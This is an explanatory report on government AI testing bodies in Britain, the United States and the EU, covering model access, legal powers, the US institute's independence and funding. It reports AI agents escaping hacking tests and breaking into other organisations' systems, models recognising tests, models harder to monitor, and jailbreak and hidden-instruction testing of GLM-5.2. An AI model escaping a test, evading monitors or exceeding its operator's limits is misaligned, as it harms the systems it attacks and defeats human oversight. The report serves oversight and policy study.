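| Canada | Hybrid: government office with an outside research programme | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known | None known |
| Japan | Coordinating office | IPA | Planned | None known; publishes guides and software |
| France | Coordinating body for existing agencies | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | None known | None known |
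| India | Hub and spokes | IndiaAI Mission | None known | None known |
| South Korea | Unit in a research institute | ETRI | Probably, after release only | Kanana Essence 1.5, not a frontier model |
| Singapore | University centre | Nanyang Technological University | Yes, red-teaming by 2024 | None known |
| Kenya | No institute announced in detail | None known | None known | None known |
| China | Coalition, not a government body | Member institutions | None known by the association itself | None known |

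## Legal powers and access to the models

A testing body's power over a model depends on whether it has access to the model, whether it can demand access if the developer refuses, and whether anyone can act on a bad result. A government can easily have one of these without the others, though people often fail to distinguish them when they say that an institute "vets" new AI systems. South Korea's institute has tested dozens of public models but has no right to see an unreleased one. The US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but evaluations by its own AI institute seem to have had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

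The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Access to models | Power to demand access | Power to act on a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | By agreement, including before release | None | None |
| US institute | By agreement, including before release | None | None |
| South Korea's institute | Public versions only | None | None |
| EU AI Office | By cooperation or on demand | Yes, though its reach over unreleased models is in dispute | Can require fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider |

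### What each grade of access can reveal

Most people use a model through a public website or API (a connection through which other software sends it requests). A tester who works this way finds out what an ordinary user could get from the product, including whether a determined user can get past its refusals. But if the model refuses to write an exploit, the tester often can't tell whether it is able to write one. The developer can also see the tester's questions, block the account or change the product during a test.

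The main benefit of an early version is time to act on what the tester finds. But the developer may keep training the model after handing it over, so the results won't always apply to the version that comes out. Long tests use up the time quickly. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a dozen runs one after another would take about three weeks. (A tester with enough computers can run them side by side.)

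A tester needs a version of the model without safeguards to tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing. This version has no classifiers and perhaps less training to refuse. Its results are closer to an upper limit on what the model can do, for example when used by a criminal who has found a new jailbreak. They don't show how hard it is to find a jailbreak, so a thorough tester also needs the protected version.

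Testers have the fullest access when they have a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. With a copy on its own computers, a testing body can ask questions it wouldn't want a company to see, such as ones based on secret weapons research. It can retrain the model to remove refusals or bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It can also study the model's internal activity, which may help show whether the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model like Kimi K3. But a closed model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and a government with a copy would have to protect it from thieves and foreign spies.

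### Agreements in Britain and the United States

AISI's published tests show that its voluntary agreements give it access to unreleased models and to closed models with their safeguards off. Developers also publish some of AISI's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on the risks of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US institute. But the agreements do not guarantee that AISI gets every new model on time, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed.

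The US institute made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The first joint tests with AISI followed within months.

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives some of the terms. CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. According to the announcement, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

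By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Voluntary access can therefore extend well beyond the public interface. However, the published terms set no minimum time for testing and do not oblige a company to change anything. NIST describes any resulting improvements as voluntary.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about these three agreements, without explaining why. It had not necessarily cancelled them, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models. But a company's promise to a government is less useful to the public if people can't look up what the company promised.

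### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. The White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and it cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

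The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose some of those partners.

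JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this, not quite accurately, as access 30 days before public release. The government might see a model much earlier than that, because trusted partners can receive it well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the wording.

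The order also differs from CAISI's agreements in who does the work. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead, while the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually helpful to a bioweapons maker but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

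*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but treats it as more than an invitation. It describes the classified benchmarks and the review period as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. That overlooks CAISI's 40 evaluations, many of which must have taken place under Trump. Still, the firm may be right about the pressure on companies, because a developer that could face export controls on its next model might hesitate to decline an invitation from the same government.

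Legally, however, the order leaves the choice to the developer. It expressly rules out any reading that would require a licence or approval for new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, objected that companies could still release powerful models as they saw fit.

### From a question to a fine in the European Union

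The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models. Its power to do so took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, those that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from things like chemical weapons, cyber-attacks or a loss of human control.

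The office usually starts by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice", and says it may turn to its formal powers where these are not sufficient. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out what can happen after that:

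1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office requests information, such as technical documentation or summaries of the training data.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.
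3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

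The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request or refusing access, without waiting for the other steps. ZDFheute's *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?* puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at a little under €400 million, based on figures for 2025. Christoph estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The right to source code may be weaker than it sounds, because source code, the program that trains or runs a model, can't be used to run the model without the weights. A good API connection with the safeguards off would probably be more useful for measuring dangerous abilities.

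The office also needs people who can use the access it gets. Before the powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts and on its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

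### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some developers received none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

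The next requests concerned particular incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the Commission's questions to both companies in October. The questions were requests for information, which are only the first step, though some outlets then called them an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not found a breach.

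On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

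The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or perhaps in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

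If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies may well argue that the Act does not apply. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not cover testing but argued that they apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

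The Commission has a second argument, which seems at least as good. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and to notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. These duties would mean little if they began only at release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

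If the dispute ends with a broad exemption, the EU could demand access to a model only once it was on the market, while AISI and CAISI would still see some models before release because the developers agreed to it.

### Dependence on developers and the cost of compulsion

The main objection to voluntary access is that a developer can shorten the testing period, supply a weaker version or skip a model altogether without breaking any law. The tester may therefore be tempted to soften a finding to get access to the next model. There is little sign of this at AISI, which published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unapproved attacks in September 2026 and still tested OpenAI's models that autumn. The greater danger may be that developers withhold things from the tester. Countries with less bargaining power, such as South Korea, are even worse off.

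Defenders of voluntary access reply that compulsion makes companies less cooperative. A company that could be fined has reason to have lawyers review every answer and to provide only what the law requires. If it trusts its tester, it may offer things that no law mentions, as developers did when they gave CAISI models without safeguards. The EU's own conduct gives this argument some support. Mätzler, who represents AI providers before the office, found its approach very cooperative until August, and the Commission still prefers dialogue.

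Legal compulsion is also slow. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, the office had specific answers in late November, and formal proceedings had not begun by early December. In those months AISI published tests of two newer OpenAI models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the office's powers began only in August and an investigation has to meet a legal standard that a test doesn't. But a model may be out of date before a legal case about it ends. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases in the first year of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but imposed no fines in that time.

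A legal right to access can also fail when another country blocks exports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the most important models itself, waited months for access because the United States had temporarily stopped exports. According to ZDFheute, an EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again and that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. A fine can put pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither company can hand over a model that the US government forbids it to export.

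None of this shows that voluntary access is enough. The EU's powers may have much of their effect without being used, if companies cooperate in the dialogues to avoid a formal request. Many developers have signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission has told signatories to expect more trust and fewer requests than companies that have not signed.

A government could also give a body like AISI a legal right to test any frontier model before release, and leave fines and bans to a regulator. Companies would probably still be more guarded than they are now, because the regulator might read the results, but they could no longer decide which models the tester sees. None of the bodies in the table above works this way. In the United States, draft legislation would give CAISI a basis in law, but the centre's standards would remain voluntary (FedScoop's *Bipartisan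 ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

### The White House accord and company-chosen auditors

In late September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies agreed on a different approach, the White House accord. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into or accessing other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times, drawing on a Reuters report. The accord is voluntary. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

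Even a technically excellent outside auditor can be in a weak position, because the company chooses it, can limit what it sees and can replace it. The EU also expects developers of the most capable models to use external experts, but its AI Office can ask what the experts did and fine a company for a misleading answer. Several European civil-society groups argue in an open letter that even this relies too much on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should itself be able to verify claims about test results and computing power.

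The accord leaves the US institute's job unclear. If companies hire their own evaluators, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" One answer is that the government can run tests that require classified information. A private auditor may lack security clearance, or not know which details of a weapon are dangerous enough to test for, while CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. A government can also run the same test on every company's models, which is hard to arrange if each company picks its own auditor and method. Models like Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer is not part of the accord, also need someone to test them.

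The accord's auditors also have a different task, which is to check whether a system works as its designers intended. A model could pass that check and still be able to break into a company's network for anyone who asks. A capability evaluation would test for that ability, but the accord's published promises do not clearly require one.

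## The United States institute and its independence

A national testing body can act as a check on AI companies only if it is free to report what it finds, including results awkward for a company or for its own government. No body inside a government is fully independent. How independent a testing body is depends mainly on who appoints its head, who can stop it from publishing, whom its staff report to, and whether a law protects it.

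The US institute is weak on all four counts. In 2026 the White House reportedly removed one director, restricted what the institute could publish and began to supervise some of its staff, and no statute prevented this. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and some of it conflicts. The institute continued to test models through the summer, and no official is known to have changed any of its findings.

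### Three names since 2023

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it in NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by that December. NIST suited a body that could not compel companies to do anything, because the agency already worked with them on voluntary standards.

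In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the United States institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's mandate made it the industry's main contact in the federal government. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in adversaries' models.

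The mandate also required CAISI to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. This fits poorly with the rest of its work, because test results may well support the case for regulation, and a body with a duty to argue against regulation has a reason to play such results down.

Even so, CAISI continued its evaluations, though observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its stated priorities did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as AI adoption at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include tests of American models for dangerous abilities, but the list does not mention them.

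The third name came from an executive order that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. By 12 October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but in the new name it means AI in general. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

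### Who appoints the director

The Commerce Department formally chooses the institute's director. In April 2026 it picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. Four days later, he no longer held the position.

Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the department had decided to go in another direction, and cites sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to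 the military supply chain.

A director who comes straight from a company the institute tests is a legitimate worry, but testing bodies routinely hire from AI companies because few other people have the skills. Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. If the Post is right, the objection was to Anthropic in particular, and the White House can overrule the department's choice for political reasons.

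Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the institute's acting director while keeping his NIST job. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute still had no permanent head.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about these departures on 13 August. Khanna (2026) cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both men. This is doubtful in Fall's case, since Mitchell, MeriTalk and another passage of Khanna's letter all describe a resignation.

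The effect on the institute may be similar either way. An acting director with a whole agency to run has less time to argue for a small part of it. Any permanent successor will also know what happened to Burns and may hesitate to publish something the White House would dislike, even if nobody forbids it.

### Who can stop publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described this as a pause while the government implemented Trump's executive order of 2 June. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. The Journal's sources linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological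 weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model helped make a pathogen could be dangerous, and a company will not want its unreleased product described in public. But a testing body can handle both problems and still publish, by leaving out details or delaying a report.

The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the NSA's new role in testing and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

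CAISI published again within weeks, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July and a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July. The Associated Press's November statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. However, no later assessment of a particular model is known, and in late November the institute's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 report as news.

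Both July reports were about Chinese models, as were CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The July reports may have appeared because the administration exempted Chinese models from the pause or lifted it for a short time. In either case, CAISI has published much more about the weaknesses of foreign models than about those of the American models it sees before release.

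Favouritism towards American companies can't fully explain the limits on publication. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The first DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no such section, though an administration that wanted only to embarrass Chinese developers would have had good reason to include one. Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for censorship in future.

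### The GLM-5.2 assessment

When the institute doesn't publish, readers lose the kind of information found in its GLM-5.2 report. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on cloud servers they controlled, so none of their questions went to Z.ai. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up properly.

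CAISI then compared GLM-5.2 with leading American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In these capability tests, the American models ran without their developers' outer safeguards, such as classifiers. The table gives scores in percent for six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
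| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
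| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The models all score above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, so their results there differ little. They differ much more in hacking and on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers, but that is much less likely with a private one. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on CAISI's own software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

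CAISI ranked the models overall using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

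CAISI also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber-attacks, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks in which the testers asked it to develop an attack without saying that the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so they are weak evidence about how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

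The testers also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. But CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the refusal tests give only a lower limit on misuse.

The Kimi K3 report also used ExploitBench, on which UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than in the earlier report, so differences of two or three points between models mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average.

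The public also learns something about American models from these reports, which include their scores for comparison. But CAISI chose the tests to show how a Chinese model ranks against others. A full report on Mythos or GPT-5.5 would need more detail on the model's particular dangers and how well its developer had dealt with them.

### What the tests counted for in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the news of the publishing stop, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented.

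According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Officials did not at first disclose the security concern behind the controls, but later described it as a narrow jailbreak.

CAISI exists to assess how serious a jailbreak is and whether a fix works. It was involved in this case, though apparently not in a central role. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. On the Monday after the first White House discussions, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. But the outcome depended on a dispute among people close to Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles,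 pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, while others pushed for terms more favourable to industry.

The institute's tests may have mattered more to lifting the controls than to introducing them. Mitchell reported that Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That would have helped officials who wanted to end the restrictions. But Anthropic stood to gain, and CAISI had reportedly just lost permission to publish, so outsiders could not compare the company's statement with the testers' own report.

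In August the senators asked six senior officials what part CAISI, the NSA and other agencies play in such decisions, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability. They had to ask because no public rule required anyone to consult the institute or act on its results.

### Whom the staff report to

The institute's staff formally report through NIST to the Commerce Department, but the White House has helped manage them since about April 2026. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the institute at that time: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

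On 12 October CNA relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account shows that the institute has formally left NIST, and it isn't clear whether the three officials have moved.

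Critics see this as political control. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The director of national intelligence leads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and the Pentagon's technology chief is a member. Speaking of the force, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried that treating model safety as a matter of national security would put it under executive secrecy and neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

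On a more hopeful reading, the institute gains influence and perhaps money. In June, people in or near the White House decided the future of Anthropic's models while the government's specialists mostly advised from outside. Officials who work nearby would find it easier to get a test result to the right person before a decision.

Britain's AISI has published critical results since its move to the Cabinet Office, even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. So the new reporting line doesn't have to silence CAISSI. But the change gives more authority to Cairncross, who reportedly helped to stop CAISSI's publications in June. Kratsios told Congress in January that the centre should focus on standards, as MeriTalk reported, which suggests that testing may not be his first priority either.

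Both readings could be right, since the institute may gain influence inside government even as it says less in public. So far, the loss of openness is better documented than any gain in influence. A full public report on a new American model would be good evidence that the White House has not taken control of what the institute can say.

### The NSA centre and the October guidance

The National Security Agency has its own AI security unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center, whose work now overlaps with CAISI's. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, while the June executive order put the NSA and two other agencies in charge of classified cyber tests. Budd noted that the order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a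 new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The NSA knows more than NIST about how foreign states attack computer networks, and it can test models against secret methods. But intelligence agencies publish little, so the public is likely to learn less if the NSA does more of the testing.

The two bodies also work together. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA centre and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for companies whose AI agents do something dangerous during training or testing. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. National Law Review described the guidance as the federal government's first effort to advise developers and users on reducing the risks of AI agents.

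The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricks an agent into an attack, the event does not count, because the agent has followed an instruction. This separates AI that exceeds its orders from ordinary hacking, where a person is behind the attack.

Its ten practices are based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit security gaps. Companies should keep agents away from the systems that monitor them, preserve logs and model weights as evidence, and shut down similar agents after an incident. Companies should restart only after checking that the improved controls would have caught the original problem.

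After making any legally required reports, a company can also voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA centre about incidents and near-misses. This could give the institute information it would never get from its own tests, although a company can choose not to report what it wants to hide. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, CAISSI can influence companies through its standards even without publishing test results.

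### No law, and the proposals to leave NIST

No statute establishes the institute or sets out its duties, so two administrations could create, rename and redirect it without a vote in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has drafted a bill to give the institute a legal basis, said it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency. Kratsios agreed in January that Congress should establish the institute in law.

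A statute that only listed the institute's present tasks would make the institute harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a secure job. The statute would not stop a president from replacing the director or holding back a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to add provisions such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish, with exceptions for secrets.

Some lawmakers also want to take the institute out of NIST. Obernolte's draft would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. This would make the institute more like a regulator, and companies might become more guarded with it. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would order a study of whether to make the institute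 a standalone agency within the department or move it to another Commerce office.

Members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the institute out of the Commerce Department and into the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). They see a possible conflict between the institute's work on safety and Commerce's mission to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the State Department has expertise in diplomacy and the War Department in military uses of AI.

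Each of these departments also answers to the president, so a move would not by itself make the institute more independent. The institute might be able to publish even less under the Department of War, which fell out with Anthropic. Energy looks like the best of the three for technical work, but NIST's reputation for neutral measurement also matters, especially to companies that lend the institute unreleased models. Transformer did not expect the institute to leave NIST soon, and the reported move towards the White House has changed who directs its staff before any decision by Congress.

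## How the United States institute is funded

Congress has given the US institute about $10 million a year since fiscal year (FY) 2024. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Accounts of the institute's budget also mention five larger figures. The $15 million figure includes a loan, the $27 million figure is a request that Congress has not granted, and the $55 million figure covers all of NIST's work on AI. The other two, $20 million and $100 million, come from bills that have not become law.

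### From the president's request to an appropriation

The president starts the process by sending Congress a budget request, which agencies support with detailed justifications. NIST published its justification for FY2027 in April 2026, about six months before the fiscal year began. A request is good evidence of what an administration wants, but it has no legal force, and Congress can provide more, less or nothing.

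The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each write a version of the 12 annual spending bills. NIST's money is in the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. In each chamber a subcommittee drafts the bill, and the full committee amends and approves it and explains in an accompanying report how agencies should use the money. The two versions often differ widely, and neither provides any money yet.

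An agency can spend money only after both chambers of Congress pass the same appropriations bill and the president signs it. The law usually sets totals for large accounts, such as the one that pays for NIST's research, without listing small units like the institute. Negotiators divide up these totals in a joint explanatory statement, which they publish with the final bill. The statement for FY2026 includes $10 million for the institute.

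Authorisation is separate from appropriation. An authorising law establishes a body, gives it duties and may set the amount that Congress can later appropriate for it. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, not the appropriations committees, write these laws for the institute. Congress could authorise $100 million a year for the institute and appropriate only $10 million. It can also appropriate money for a body that no statute establishes, as it has done for the institute since FY2024.

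NIST's FY2026 funding changed greatly between the administration's request and the final agreement. The administration asked for $325 million less than in FY2025, while a House subcommittee proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed more than the House subcommittee, and the final agreement provided more still.

| Stage of NIST's FY2026 budget | Total for NIST |
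|---|---|
| FY2025 level, for comparison | $1.157 billion |
| President's request | about $0.83 billion |
| House subcommittee, July 2025 | $1.28 billion |
| Senate committee, July 2025 | $1.605 billion |
| Enacted, January 2026 | $1.847 billion |

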